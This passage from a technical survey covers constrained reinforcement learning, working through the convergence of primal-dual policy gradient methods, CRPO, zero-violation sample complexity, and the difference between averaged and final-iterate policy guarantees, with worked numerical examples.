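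With η = 0.1 and starting values p = 0.6 and λ = 1, one turn around the optimum takes about 63 steps and increases the distance from it by 37%. After about 340 steps, p reaches 0. From then on, p repeatedly sweeps from 0 to 1 and back while λ moves between roughly 0.5 and 1.5. A smaller η slows the outward drift but can't reverse it. Decreasing the step size over time can't reverse it either, because each step still multiplies the squared distance by a number above 1. Using the new value of p in the multiplier update stops the drift. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays constant, so (p, λ) follows a closed loop and gets no closer to the optimum.

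The average of p behaves much better. Each change in λ equals η times the current excess over the limit, so adding up T updates gives

(average of p) − 0.5 = (λ_T − λ_0)/(ηT)

as long as the multiplier never hits zero. It doesn't in this run, and λ stays bounded, so the average tends to 0.5. After 1,000 steps it is within 0.006 of the optimum, while p itself still covers its whole range. An engineer who plots the running average will see a converged curve, and one who deploys the final policy may get one that acts every time. Algorithms that stop the cycling have to change the updates themselves.

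### Poor policies without a useful gradient

Agarwal and colleagues use a chain of states to show what can happen without coverage. The agent starts at one end, and the only reward is at the other. In a simplified version, the agent faces 20 decisions in a row, each with one correct action. A wrong action ends the attempt with an objective cost of 0, and 20 correct actions give an objective cost of −1. If the policy picks the correct action with probability θ in every state, then J_0 = −θ²⁰, and the derivative with respect to any one state's probability is −θ¹⁹.

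At θ = 1/4, that derivative is about 4 × 10⁻¹² in size, although the policy is almost one unit worse than the optimum. Exact gradient ascent with step size 1 would need about four billion steps to escape. At θ = 0 the gradient is exactly zero, so a worthless policy is a stationary point. More samples would not help, because plain policy gradient needs a number of steps exponential in the length of the chain even with exact gradients, according to the summary of the original result in *MADE* (2021), a paper on exploration.

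Starting episodes in every state helps. If each of the 20 states is equally likely to be the first, the derivative for the last decision is at least 1/20 in size, whatever the policy does elsewhere. The agent learns the last decision, which makes the one before it worth learning, and so on back to the start. Another option is to change the objective. In a test on the original chain, *MADE* compares the plain gradient with two entropy-based regularisers and with its own regulariser, which favours parts of the environment that the agent has rarely visited. *MADE*'s regulariser converged fastest, but this is one small experiment.

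The gradient can also be large and point the wrong way. In *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, DeWeese and Qu (2026) place an agent on the fourth of seven squares in a row, with discount factor γ = 0.9. The cost per step is −1 in square 1, 3 in squares 5 and 6, −20 in square 7, and 0 elsewhere. Always moving right gives a total discounted cost of −140.67. Always moving left gives only −7.29, but this policy is stationary. If the agent takes one step right from square 4 and then returns to the left-moving policy, its total cost is −3.2, which is worse than −7.29, so the gradient at square 4 points away from moving right. The gradient is zero in squares 5 to 7 because the agent never visits them.

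The policy class in this example is complete, so the failure comes entirely from lack of coverage. Staying on square 7 for one extra step would save about 18. Giving that square any positive starting probability makes the gradient there non-zero, so the left-moving policy is no longer stationary. However, the gradient is tiny if the starting probability is tiny.

### Local optima from a restricted policy class

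Coverage is not enough when the policy class forces different states to share parameters. The main example in DeWeese and Qu's paper, borrowed from earlier work by Bhandari and Russo, has two states, L and R. Switching states costs 2, staying in L costs 1 and staying in R costs nothing. The policy must choose "right" with the same probability θ in both states, as if the agent could not tell them apart. With γ = 0.8 and 60% of episodes starting in L, solving the value equations gives

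J(θ) = 5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ²

This curve rises from 5.4 at θ = 0 to a peak near θ = 0.32 and then falls to 1.2 at θ = 1. Gradient descent from any θ below the peak ends at θ = 0, where the cost is more than four times the optimal cost. The class contains the policy that always chooses "right", which is the best of all policies, restricted or not, so a class can have a bad local optimum even when it contains the global one.

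The slope of 7.8 at θ = 0 combines two effects. In L, choosing "right" once and then always "left" raises the cost by 1.8, because the agent incurs a cost for switching to R and another for switching back. In R, choosing "right" once keeps the agent in place and lowers the cost by 1.2. The always-left policy spends most of its time in L, so the policy gradient weights the first effect by 4.6 and the second by 0.4. With a full policy class, the agent could learn each state's action separately. It would first learn to stay in R. Moving there from L would then cost 2 in total instead of 6.8, so the agent would learn to move as well. This cannot happen here because the two states share one parameter.

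DeWeese and Qu call the ordinary policy gradient myopic. Near θ = 0, a trajectory that chooses "right" m times has probability at most θ^m. Trajectories with two or more such choices therefore contribute nothing to the first derivative at zero, although they are the ones in which moving right improves the return.

The proposed remedy treats a random policy as a distribution over deterministic policies. The learner draws one of them, follows it for k steps, and then draws again, so the gradient compares the effects of k consecutive steps under each deterministic policy. In the two-state example, the slope at θ = 0 is 7.8 for k = 1, about 1.1 for k = 2 and about −1.1 for k = 3, so the bad local minimum disappears at k = 3. As k grows, the cost approaches a straight line between the costs of the two deterministic policies, which has no bad local minimum.

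For costs between −g_max and g_max, they prove that at any critical point of the k-step objective covered by their theorem, the expected cost of a deterministic policy drawn from the distribution exceeds that of the best deterministic policy in the class by at most

8γ^k g_max/(1 − γ)

Projected gradient descent reaches this level up to an error that shrinks like 1/T, where T is the number of steps. The result requires the class to contain every distribution over the chosen deterministic policies, but it doesn't require coverage or gradient dominance. The simplest form of the class stores one weight per policy, so including every deterministic policy for |S| states and |A| actions would take |A|^|S| weights.

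The bound is loose for small k. In the two-state example it is 80 × 0.8^k, which drops below 1 only at k = 20, although k = 3 already removes the trap. Longer windows also take more computation to simulate, and for very large k the method amounts to evaluating each deterministic policy in full.

Restrictions on what an agent can observe produce the same kind of trap. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose a number, 0 or 1, and each sees only its own current number. Matching on 1 earns a larger reward than matching on 0, but changing numbers carries a penalty. The policy pair that always chooses 0 is stationary even though every joint state has positive starting probability. Its cost is −24.2, compared with −95.8 for always choosing 1. Neither agent gains by switching alone, and if both switch together, one step is too short to recover the penalty. Again, k = 3 is enough.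 A third example, with two agents on either side of a wall, needs k = 7, so the right window depends on how long a better plan takes to produce a net gain.

DeWeese and Qu do not treat constraints. One could apply the k-step gradient to L_λ at fixed multipliers, but the best deterministic policy would be the wrong benchmark for many constrained problems. In the one-state problem above, for example, neither deterministic policy is optimal.

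### Capped multipliers and fixed penalties

If the cap on the multiplier is too low, training can settle at a policy that violates the constraint, as in the Left/Right problem. This can also happen when the cap equals the best multiplier. In the one-state problem with a cap of 1, every pair with λ = 1 and p ≥ 0.5 is a fixed point, because the policy gradient is zero and the multiplier cannot rise.

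The cap must therefore exceed the best multiplier. For rewards between 0 and 1, Ding and colleagues set the cap at 1/((1 − γ)ξ), where ξ is the margin in Slater's condition. In the one-state problem, the policy p = 0 has a margin of 0.5, which gives a safe cap of 2. In a large problem, the designer may not know a policy with a positive margin.

This difficulty is worse with fixed penalties, because their weights never adjust. Suppose the one-state problem has a squared penalty w(p − 0.5)², charged only when p exceeds 0.5. For any w of at least 1, the penalized objective is then optimized at p = 0.5 + 1/(2w). With w = 10 the trained policy is still 0.05 over the limit, and no finite weight would remove the excess entirely.

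Raising the cap on λ solves the problem only if a large enough penalty on the violated cost leads to a feasible policy. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) assume this in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, requiring every local minimum of the constraint cost to satisfy the limit. Their method, RCPO, trains the policy on the reward minus λ times a penalty and raises λ slowly while the policy violates the constraint. They first prove convergence with λ kept between zero and λ_max. Under the assumption, they then let λ_max be infinite and conclude that the limiting policy is feasible.

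In a finite CMDP with coverage and a full policy class, gradient dominance implies this assumption for discounted costs whenever a feasible policy exists. The assumption can fail without coverage or without a full policy class. If the two-state cost J(θ) above is the constraint cost, with a limit of 3, always choosing "right" is feasible, with a cost of 1.2. A learner at θ = 0 has a cost of 5.4, so its multiplier λ rises, but J increases with θ there. Once λ is large enough to outweigh the objective, the policy stays at θ = 0, and raising λ further only strengthens the push toward that point. The moat example fails in the same way, with a full policy class but no coverage. If its cost must stay below −50, the left-moving policy violates the limit at every step of training, and no value of the multiplier makes the learner leave that policy.

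Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. They write that without the assumption, the algorithm is guaranteed only to reach a stationary solution, which may be infeasible. The constraint then acts as a regularising term, and λ_max sets its maximum strength.

Even when the assumption holds, their result guarantees only that the policy reached is feasible. In their example, a robot has a limit on its average motor torque, and applying no torque is a feasible local minimum of the constraint cost. A robot that stands still therefore satisfies the guarantee just as well as one that walks within the limit.

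In their experiments with neural networks, one fixed penalty transferred poorly between tasks. With a torque limit of 25%, a penalty weight of 0.1 left a simulated humanoid at 28.5%. The same weight held a simulated cheetah to 13.9% but reduced its reward to about zero. The adaptive multiplier gave the cheetah a reward of 1,547 at 26.7%, slightly over the limit. Raising the humanoid's penalty weight to 100 gave a torque of 30.5%. If training found the exact minimum, a higher weight would never increase the cost being penalised, so that run probably stopped short of the minimum. The comparison is not exact, because the training penalty was a discounted sum and the reported torque is an average.

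### What the two-timescale theorems establish

The convergence proof for RCPO belongs to an older family of proofs for methods that update the policy and the multipliers λ with step sizes that shrink at different rates, so that the multipliers' step becomes negligible relative to the policy's. These proofs treat λ as constant while the policy converges, and treat the policy as already converged while λ changes. They allow noisy gradients and restricted policy classes, so they apply more widely than the optimality proofs, but they establish convergence only to a set of stationary points.

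A recent example is the algorithm in Guin and Bhatnagar's *A Policy Gradient Approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which updates the value estimates fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest. In the abstract, they claim convergence to a "constrained optimal policy", but their theorems are weaker. For a fixed multiplier, the policy parameters converge to the set where the projected approximate gradient is zero. The multipliers converge to the set where their own projected drift is zero.

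A zero gradient does not rule out the local minima described above. The gradient is also approximate because it relies on linear value estimates, so its zeros need not be zeros of the true gradient. The projection keeps each multiplier within a bounded range, and a multiplier at its upper bound has no projected drift even if the policy violates the corresponding constraint. Guin and Bhatnagar describe their limit set as the multipliers with zero approximate constraint violation, but the set as defined also includes these multipliers at the upper bound.

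The usual argument for separating the speeds also requires the policy to have a single limit for each fixed λ, and this limit must vary continuously with λ. The one-state problem violates this condition. Its limit is p = 1 for λ below 1 and p = 0 for λ above 1, and at λ = 1 the policy stays wherever it is. With step sizes η_1 for the policy and η_2 for the multiplier, the continuous path keeps η_2x² + η_1y² constant. If η_2 is a hundredth of η_1 and p swings across its whole range, λ stays within 0.05 of its best value.

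A slower multiplier therefore stabilizes λ but not the policy. At step k, step sizes of k^(−0.6) for the policy and k^(−0.9) for the multiplier satisfy the usual summability conditions, and the ratio of the second to the first tends to zero, as required. With exact gradients, the multiplier converges to 1 while p keeps oscillating, unless the run starts exactly at the optimum. Every policy visited in this oscillation is stationary at λ = 1, so proving that the iterates approach the stationary set would not determine which policy training returns.

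Under the premises of the optimality proofs, with exact value estimates and a high enough cap, if the iterates converge to a single stationary pair, the limiting policy is optimal. The older theorems don't give a convergence rate. Ding and colleagues object that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow, that the policy can oscillate and exceed its limits during any finite run, and that the two step sizes are hard to tune.

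## Convergence theorems for averaged policies

In the one-state problem, the policy circled the optimum while its average converged to it. The standard convergence rates for gradient methods on CMDPs depend on the same effect.

### Natural policy gradient with multipliers

Ding and colleagues introduced the natural policy gradient primal-dual method, NPG-PD, in 2020 and extended its theory in their 2023 paper. It keeps the primal-dual loop but changes the policy step. A natural policy gradient multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. For softmax policies and one limit, the updates become

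π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s) · exp(−(η_1/(1 − γ)) · [Q_0(s, a) + λ_t Q_1(s, a)])

λ_{t+1} = Proj(λ_t + η_2 (J_1(π_t) − b_1))

The policy update multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on its combined Q-value, then rescales the probabilities in each state to sum to one. The projection keeps the Lagrange multiplier between 0 and 2/((1 − γ)ξ), where ξ is the margin in Slater's condition.

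The state frequency d(s), which appears in the ordinary policy gradient, is missing here because the Fisher matrix contains the same factor and its inverse cancels it. The agent therefore corrects a bad action in a rarely visited state as fast as anywhere else, provided it knows the Q-values there. In the seven-square example, a softmax policy that almost always moves left would still learn to stay on square 7, and then to walk towards it. If the agent had to estimate the Q-values from samples, it would first have to reach square 7 often enough to learn the value of staying there.

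With rewards and utilities between 0 and 1 per step, η_1 = 2 log|A|, η_2 = 2(1 − γ)/√T and exact Q-values, Ding and colleagues prove that after T steps

average of J_0(π_t) − J_0* ≤ 7/((1 − γ)²√T)

average of J_1(π_t) − b_1 ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ)/((1 − γ)²√T)

Neither bound depends on the number of states or on the starting distribution. For the basic loop with direct parameterization, the same paper proves only a T^(−1/4) rate. That bound grows with |S||A|/(1 − γ)⁶ and with the square of a coverage ratio. It also requires an initial policy whose objective is at least as good as the constrained optimum.

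The constants are still large. At γ = 0.99 the objective ranges over 100 units, and bringing the guaranteed average gap down to one unit takes 4.9 billion steps. With a margin of ξ = 0.01, guaranteeing an average violation of at most one unit takes about 4 trillion steps. The sum 2/ξ + 4ξ is lowest at ξ ≈ 0.71. A problem with a larger margin also satisfies Slater's condition at that smaller ξ, so the 4ξ term does not worsen its guarantee.

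### The regret argument

The proof treats the policy and the multiplier as two players and compares each with a fixed alternative. A player's regret is its accumulated shortfall relative to that alternative.

For the policy, the alternative is the optimal policy π*. The performance difference lemma expresses the Lagrangian gap between π_t and π* exactly, without any convexity. Substituting the multiplicative update splits this gap into two parts. One is the amount by which the step reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π* to the current policy, a measure of how different their action probabilities are. This divergence is at most log|A| for a uniform first policy and never negative, so its total reduction is bounded. The other part is bounded by the improvement in the Lagrangian at that step. If λ were fixed, these improvements would add up to a bounded total. Because λ moves, a remainder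 proportional to η_2 is left over. Together these give

average of [J_0(π_t) − J_0* + λ_t(J_1(π_t) − J_1(π*))] ≤ log|A|/(η_1T) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + 2η_2/(1 − γ)³

For the multiplier, the alternative is any fixed λ in the permitted range. Expanding the squared distance between λ_t and λ and adding up over the run gives, for λ_0 = 0,

average of (λ − λ_t)(J_1(π_t) − b_1) ≤ λ²/(2η_2T) + η_2/(2(1 − γ)²)

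We add the two inequalities. Since π* stays within the limit, we can drop the terms containing λ_t, which leaves a bound on the average gap plus λ times the average excess over the limit. Setting λ = 0 gives the bound on the average gap.

Bounding the violation is harder because policies that break the limit can have a lower objective cost than π*, so the average gap may be negative even when the excess is large. The proof uses the average of the run's occupancy measures, which is the occupancy measure of some policy π′ whose costs equal the averages over the run. By strong duality, the objective cost of π′ is below J_0* by at most λ* times its excess. The cap on λ is twice the bound on λ* so that setting λ to the cap leaves at least half of the weight on the excess after this amount is subtracted. The excess must therefore be small.

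The rate contains a square root because the multiplier changes between iterations. One error term shrinks with η_2 and another grows as η_2 shrinks, and the choice of η_2 that best balances them gives an error of order 1/√T. Without a constraint, the same argument gives 1/T.

None of this stops the policy and multiplier from circling. In the one-state problem, the log-odds of acting change by η_1(1 − λ) each step, so the policy still reverses direction only after the multiplier λ has passed its optimal value. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran NPG-PD on a similar problem, a two-action constrained bandit, and its policies kept oscillating.

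### Function approximation

For large state spaces, Ding and colleagues analyse log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of an action is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of d features. The learner fits each Q-function by a linear regression on the same features and uses the fitted weights as the natural gradient. The average gap is then at most

C/((1 − γ)⁵√T) + ((2 + 4/ξ)/(1 − γ)²) · (√(|A| ε_bias) + √(κ|A| ε_est/(1 − γ)))

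for a constant C that does not depend on T. The estimation error ε_est comes from fitting the regression with finite data. The transfer error ε_bias is the squared error of the best fit to the current policy's data, measured in the states that the optimal policy visits. The number κ compares the features seen under the training distribution with those the optimal policy would see, so a coverage assumption returns at this point. The violation has a bound of the same form.

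More training does not reduce the second part. With γ = 0.9, four actions, ξ = 1 and a squared error ε_bias of 10⁻⁴, the transfer term alone is 12, which is more than the whole range of the objective. This ε_bias corresponds to a typical error of 0.01 in Q-values that range up to 10. Reducing the transfer term to 0.1 would require a squared error of about 7 × 10⁻⁹.

The transfer error also explains why this theorem is consistent with the local optimum in the two-state problem with a shared parameter. The always-left policy spends 92% of its time in L, where choosing "right" once raises the cost, so a regression on its data gives "right" a bad score in both states. The optimal policy spends 88% of its time in R, where that score has the wrong sign. The transfer error is therefore large, and the bound does not rule out getting stuck at the local optimum.

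In the 2020 analysis, NPG-PD with function approximation needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ samples to bring both averages within ε, and the extended version of the analysis lowers this to ε⁻⁴. *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) reports that a later primal-dual method needs about ε⁻² samples, also for averages.

### Three things called averaging

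A mixture policy draws one of the T iterates at random and follows it for a whole episode, so its expected costs equal the averages that the theorems bound.

Averaging occupancy measures gives the policy π′ from the proof. If d_t is the occupancy measure of the t-th iterate, then

π′(a | s) = Σ_t d_t(s, a) / Σ_t d_t(s)

so each iterate counts in state s in proportion to how often it goes there. It has the same expected costs as the mixture, but it is one ordinary policy.

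Averaging action probabilities gives every policy iterate equal weight in each state, even if that policy rarely visits the state. This average is the easiest to compute from a table of policies, but the theorems do not cover it.

Suppose a training run on the Left/Right problem with q = 7/9 spends 4/7 of its steps at the always-right policy and 3/7 at the always-left policy. A method that solves the MDP exactly for each multiplier would alternate between these two policies.

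| What is averaged | Behaviour in Left | J_0 | J_1 (limit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policies (mixture) | Always right in 4/7 of episodes, always left in the rest | −0.89 | 0 |
| Occupancy measures | "Left" with probability 1/2 | −0.89 | 0 |
| Action probabilities | "Left" with probability 3/7 | −0.96 | 0.04 |

The mixture and the averaged occupancy measure are both optimal, but averaging the action probabilities gives a policy that exceeds the constraint limit. Training for longer in the same proportions would not reduce the excess.

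The excess is small here, but it can be large. For example, suppose an agent starts at Home and at each step can stay there or go to Road, where it remains. Only driving fast on Road has a constraint cost, which is 1 per step. One iterate never leaves Home, but its action table assigns probability 1 to driving fast on Road. Another leaves at once and drives slowly. Both have zero constraint cost, and so do their mixture and their averaged occupancy measure, because only the second iterate ever reaches Road. The averaged action table leaves Home with probability 1/2 at each step and then drives fast half of the time. With γ = 0.9, its constraint cost is 4.09, out of a possible 9.

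Averaging the weights of neural networks is a further operation again, and none of these theorems applies to it.

### Switching gradients instead of weighting them

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, dispense with multipliers. Their method, constraint-rectified policy optimization, repeats the following steps.

1. Estimate the Q-functions and expected costs of the current policy.
2. If every constraint cost is within its limit plus a tolerance τ, add the policy to a list and take one step that lowers J_0.
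3. Otherwise pick any cost that exceeds its limit by more than τ and take one step that lowers it.

At the end, the algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from the list. In the one-state problem, p climbs to 0.5 + τ and then stays within about one step of that value, without circling.

For tabular softmax policies and natural gradient steps, Xu and colleagues prove that both the expected objective gap and the excess over each limit are at most of order

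√(|S||A|)/((1 − γ)^1.5 √T)

when τ is of the same order. The proof again tracks the divergence from π* to the current policy. An objective step reduces it by roughly the step size times the current gap in J_0. A constraint step reduces it by at least roughly the step size times τ, because the current policy exceeds the limit by more than τ and π* does not exceed it at all. The total reduction is bounded. If more than half of the steps were constraint steps, their contribution alone would be too large, unless the listed policies were better than π* on average. Otherwise the list holds at least half of the iterates, and their average gap is small.

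This argument compares the iterates only with a feasible π*. It needs neither strong duality nor a margin, so ξ does not appear in the bound. The factor √(|S||A|) is absent from the tabular NPG-PD bound, but that theorem assumes exact Q-values, while the CRPO theorem allows for errors in estimated ones. Xu and colleagues also claimed that under function approximation the violation shrinks faster for CRPO, at 1/√T, than for NPG-PD, at T^(−1/4). That was correct for the 2020 analysis of NPG-PD, but the extended analysis has since matched the 1/√T rate. The CRPO result for neural networks with one hidden layer of width m adds an error of order m^(−1/8), so halving that error takes 256 times as many neurons.

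NPG-PD and CRPO differ more in what they guarantee than in how fast they converge. NPG-PD bounds only the average violation over its iterates. Every policy on CRPO's list exceeds each limit by at most τ, up to estimation error, and only the objective is averaged. The listed policy with the lowest J_0 is at least as good as the average, so with accurate estimates one could keep only that policy. The same selection is not guaranteed to work for a primal-dual run, because the iterates with a low objective cost may be the ones that break the limit.

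A multiplier reacts late because it has to fall back towards zero after the policy has returned within its limit, and it needs a starting value, a step size and a cap. On two simulated control tasks, Xu and colleagues found that a primal-dual baseline was very sensitive to the multiplier's step size and tended to over- or under-enforce the limits even with the best-tuned value. CRPO replaces these settings with τ, which deliberately permits a small violation. If τ is set below the level that the proof requires, the list may be short or empty.

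Both depend on the violated cost having a useful gradient. In the two-state problem with a shared parameter and a limit of 3, CRPO started at θ = 0.2 takes constraint steps into the trap at θ = 0, and its list stays empty. The empty list makes the failure obvious, whereas a primal-dual method would still return a policy.

### The price of zero violation

Training against a tighter limit, b_1 − δ, is a simple way to remove the remaining violation. Ding and colleagues show that if δ is of order ε and ε is below ξ/2, NPG-PD brings the average violation to zero in O(1/ε²) steps, with the average gap still of order ε. They double the multiplier's cap to allow for the smaller margin.

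Tightening the limit by δ raises the optimal objective cost by at most δ/((1 − γ)ξ). The bound comes from mixing the optimal policy with the policy that has margin ξ, giving the latter a weight of δ/ξ. The mixture meets the tighter limit, and its objective cost exceeds the optimal policy's by at most δ/ξ times the gap between the two policies' objective costs, which is at most 1/(1 − γ). In the Left/Right problem, this gap is twice the margin, so the argument bounds the increase from tightening the limit by 0.05 at 0.10, which is also the exact increase.

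Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2023), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to general parameterized policies. They report zero violation with about 1/((1 − γ)⁶ε⁴) samples, while the objective converges only up to the error of the policy class. Strong duality can fail for such classes, so they assume bounded multipliers. They also assume that the Fisher matrix has no eigenvalue near zero. Gaussian policies with a linear mean can satisfy the Fisher matrix assumption, but log-linear policies do not, as Lu and colleagues note.

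Even when the average violation is zero, individual iterates can violate the constraint. For example, if the limit in the one-state problem were tightened to 0.45, the basic loop would still move p above 0.5 at some iterations.

Any method that insists on zero violation has to pay in data. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, consider a learner with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair. Let ζ, the Slater constant, be the largest margin that any policy achieves. Ignoring logarithms and constants, they show that the learner needs

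- |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples if the objective gap and the violation may both be up to ε, which is the same as for an unconstrained MDP
- |S||A|/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples if the violation must be zero.

The upper and lower bounds for zero violation match. The two formulas differ because tightening the limit can worsen the objective. A learner that knows the costs only to within e has to tighten the limit by about e, which can worsen the objective by e/((1 − γ)ζ). Keeping that loss below ε requires e to be about (1 − γ)ζε, and substituting this accuracy into the first formula gives the second, which is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). At γ = 0.99, this factor is 10,000 for ζ = 1 and falls to 1 only when ζ reaches its maximum of 100.

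The factor 1/ζ² also appears in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound with this factor for long-run average rewards. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies learners that must collect whole episodes of length H instead of querying a simulator. It gives upper bounds of |S||A|H³/ε² samples when small constraint violations are allowed and |S||A|H⁵/(ε²ζ²) when none are. The lower bound for learners with a simulator also applies here, because they can use it to generate the same episodes.

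These lower bounds hold for every algorithm, so no gradient method can beat them, but they don't show that a gradient method can reach the bound. Vaswani and colleagues attain it by estimating the transition table, solving an MDP exactly for each multiplier and returning a mixture policy.

### Deploying an averaged policy

Mondal and Aggarwal object that an average can balance a large violation at one step with a smaller one later, which makes such guarantees unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Lu and colleagues add that a mixture policy requires storing every iterate, and that its constraint guarantee holds only in expectation over the draw. In the Left/Right run above, an operator who draws one policy and keeps it has a 4/7 chance of deploying the always-right policy, which exceeds its limit by 0.22 for as long as it is used.

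The storage problem is the easier one to avoid. An operator who needs only one draw can choose the step number at random before training and save only that iterate. This does not improve safety. Redrawing for every episode would make the long-run average respect the limit, but it requires storing all the iterates.

Ding and colleagues justify averaging on the grounds that even in convex constrained optimisation the iterates do not improve steadily, so some form of averaging is needed. Averaging can also be defended on the grounds that a CMDP limits only an expected cost, so even the optimal Left/Right policy exceeds the limit in some episodes. Someone who cannot accept a violation in any single deployment needs a different constraint as well as a different algorithm. But this second defence does not cover the random draw of a policy, because a bad draw persists, whereas chance within episodes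 averages out as the deployed policy runs.

In a finite problem with a known transition table, it is better to deploy π′, which has the same expected costs as the mixture but doesn't require drawing a policy at random. Without the table, one could train a new policy to imitate episodes generated by the mixture, since the actions in each state occur in the proportions that define π′ when the data are discounted in the same way. The imitation error would add to the bounds, and the mixture would still have to be stored while it generates the data. The alternative is to change the updates so that the final policy itself converges, but so far this has led to slower rates or required stronger assumptions.

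## Convergence theorems for the final policy

A last-iterate theorem guarantees that the final policy is ε-optimal. No such theorem can hold for the basic loop, even in the one-state problem, where the policy and multiplier circle the optimum or drift away from it. Researchers have proved last-iterate theorems using four methods that damp this motion: regularising both the policy and the multiplier, extrapolating the gradient in optimistic steps, running dual descent on an entropy-regularised problem, and adding quadratic penalties, including the augmented Lagrangian.

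### Regularising both players

In their 2023 last-iterate paper, Ding and colleagues add two terms to the Lagrangian. Let H(π) be the policy's entropy, the expected discounted sum of −log π(a | s) over an episode. In cost form, the altered Lagrangian is

L_τ(π, λ) = J_0(π) + λ(J_1(π) − b_1) − τH(π) − (τ/2)λ²

The policy minimises this function, so the entropy term favours randomness. The multiplier maximises it, so the last term holds λ down. The original Lagrangian can be completely flat in the policy at the best multiplier, but the altered one has exactly one saddle point. Regularised policy gradient primal-dual (RPG-PD) moves both variables towards it with a common step size η:

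π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s)^(1−ητ) · exp(−η Q̃_t(s, a))

λ_{t+1} = Proj((1 − ητ)λ_t + η(J_1(π_t) − b_1))

Here Q̃_t is the expected combined cost after taking action a, including later entropy terms. The method also keeps every action probability above a small floor so that the logarithms stay bounded. It differs from NPG-PD only in this floor, the entropy terms, and the factor 1 − ητ, which shrinks the log-probabilities and the multiplier slightly at every step.

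In the one-state problem, write u for the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)). The updates become

u ← (1 − ητ)u − η(λ − 1)

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(p − 0.5)

With η = τ = 0.1, the pair (p, λ) spirals inward to a fixed point at p ≈ 0.596 and λ ≈ 0.961. Near this point, each turn of the spiral takes about 127 steps and cuts the remaining distance to about a third. The policy settles about 0.1 over its limit of 0.5 because λ stops changing only when p − 0.5 = τλ.

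Reducing τ to 0.01 reduces the excess to 0.01, but with η = 0.1 the pair then moves outward again, because the damping outweighs the outward drift only when the step size η is below about 8τ. An accurate limit therefore requires a small τ, which requires a small η, and the pair approaches the limit at a rate of only ητ per step.

Tightening the limit can remove the excess. If τ = 0.1 and the one-state learner trains against a limit of 0.4, the fixed point is exactly p = 0.5 and λ = 1. Ding and colleagues prove that, in general, a suitable tightening removes the excess for small ε. This is stronger than zero average violation because every sufficiently late policy respects the true limit.

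The convergence theorem measures the distance Φ_t to the regularised saddle point. It combines the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, weighted by how often the regularised optimum visits each state, with half the squared error in the multiplier. After t steps this distance is at most

e^(−ητt) · Φ_1 + (η/τ) · C²

where C depends on the discount factor, the margin ξ in Slater's condition and, weakly, on the number of actions. The first term shrinks quickly, but the second does not shrink with t. Errors in J_0 and J_1 are of the order of √Φ, so accuracy ε requires η/τ to be about ε². Ding and colleagues take τ of order ε² and η of order ε⁴, which gives about 1/(ητ) = ε⁻⁶ steps up to logarithms.

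For γ = 0.9, ξ = 1, four actions and τ = 0.01, C is about 110. Reducing the second term to 0.01 requires η ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁹, and the first term then takes about 12 billion steps to shrink by a factor of e. The bound does not grow with the number of states, but it is far too loose for planning a training run.

Ding and colleagues state that RPG-PD does not need an exploratory starting distribution, and their theorem assumes only Slater's condition. However, Lu and colleagues' October 2026 paper lists coverage as a condition for the tabular version, but not for the log-linear one. The theorem's wording supports Ding and colleagues, but converting its guarantee into one for an ε-optimal policy involves a problem-dependent constant that they do not spell out.

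### Optimistic steps

Regularisation changes the problem being solved. The other method in the 2023 paper, optimistic policy gradient primal-dual (OPG-PD), leaves it unchanged and alters the step instead. It maintains two copies of each variable. In the policy's case,

π_t = Proj(π̂_t − ηQ_{t−1})

π̂_{t+1} = Proj(π̂_t − ηQ_t)

where Q_t is the table of combined Q-values at the pair (π_t, λ_t), and the projection acts in each state separately. The first line predicts where the policy is heading from the previous Q-values. The second takes the real step from π̂_t, using the Q-values at the predicted pair. The multiplier follows the same pattern with the excess over the limit.

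Away from the boundaries, applying this idea to the basic loop replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. On a circle, the ordinary gradient points along the tangent, so a step of any length lands outside the circle. The extrapolated direction turns slightly inward because it continues the rotation from the previous gradient to the current one.

In the one-state problem with η = 0.1, after a brief start-up effect, the squared distance from the optimum shrinks at each step by the factor (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2 ≈ 0.990. One turn around the optimum takes about 62 steps and reduces the distance by 27%, whereas the basic loop increases it by 37%. The method converges to the true optimum, and each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about 450 steps.

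A method converges linearly when the number of steps it needs to reach error ε is proportional to log(1/ε). Ding and colleagues prove a rate of this type for OPG-PD, stated as log²(1/ε). They assume coverage and that all optimal policies visit the states with the same frequencies. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) proposed another optimistic method, ReLOAD, and Lu and colleagues report a last-iterate guarantee for it but no rate.

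### Dual descent on a smoothed problem

Dual descent solves the unconstrained problem for each λ, then adjusts λ according to how much the solution exceeds the constraint limit. In the one-state problem, this can find the best multiplier but not the best policy, because the solution jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 as λ passes 1.

Entropy alone repairs this. With the term −τH(p) added, the problem at each λ has the single solution

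p(λ) = 1/(1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ))

which replaces the jump with a smooth slope. At τ = 0.1, a multiplier of 0.9 gives p ≈ 0.73 and a multiplier of 1.1 gives p ≈ 0.27. The update λ ← λ + β(p(λ) − 0.5) then reduces a small error in λ by the factor 1 − β/(4τ), or 0.75 for β = 0.1, without overshooting. The final policy is simply p(λ) at the final multiplier. It meets the limit exactly, because λ stops moving only when p = 0.5. With several policies at the limit to choose from, entropy would still bias the choice among them.

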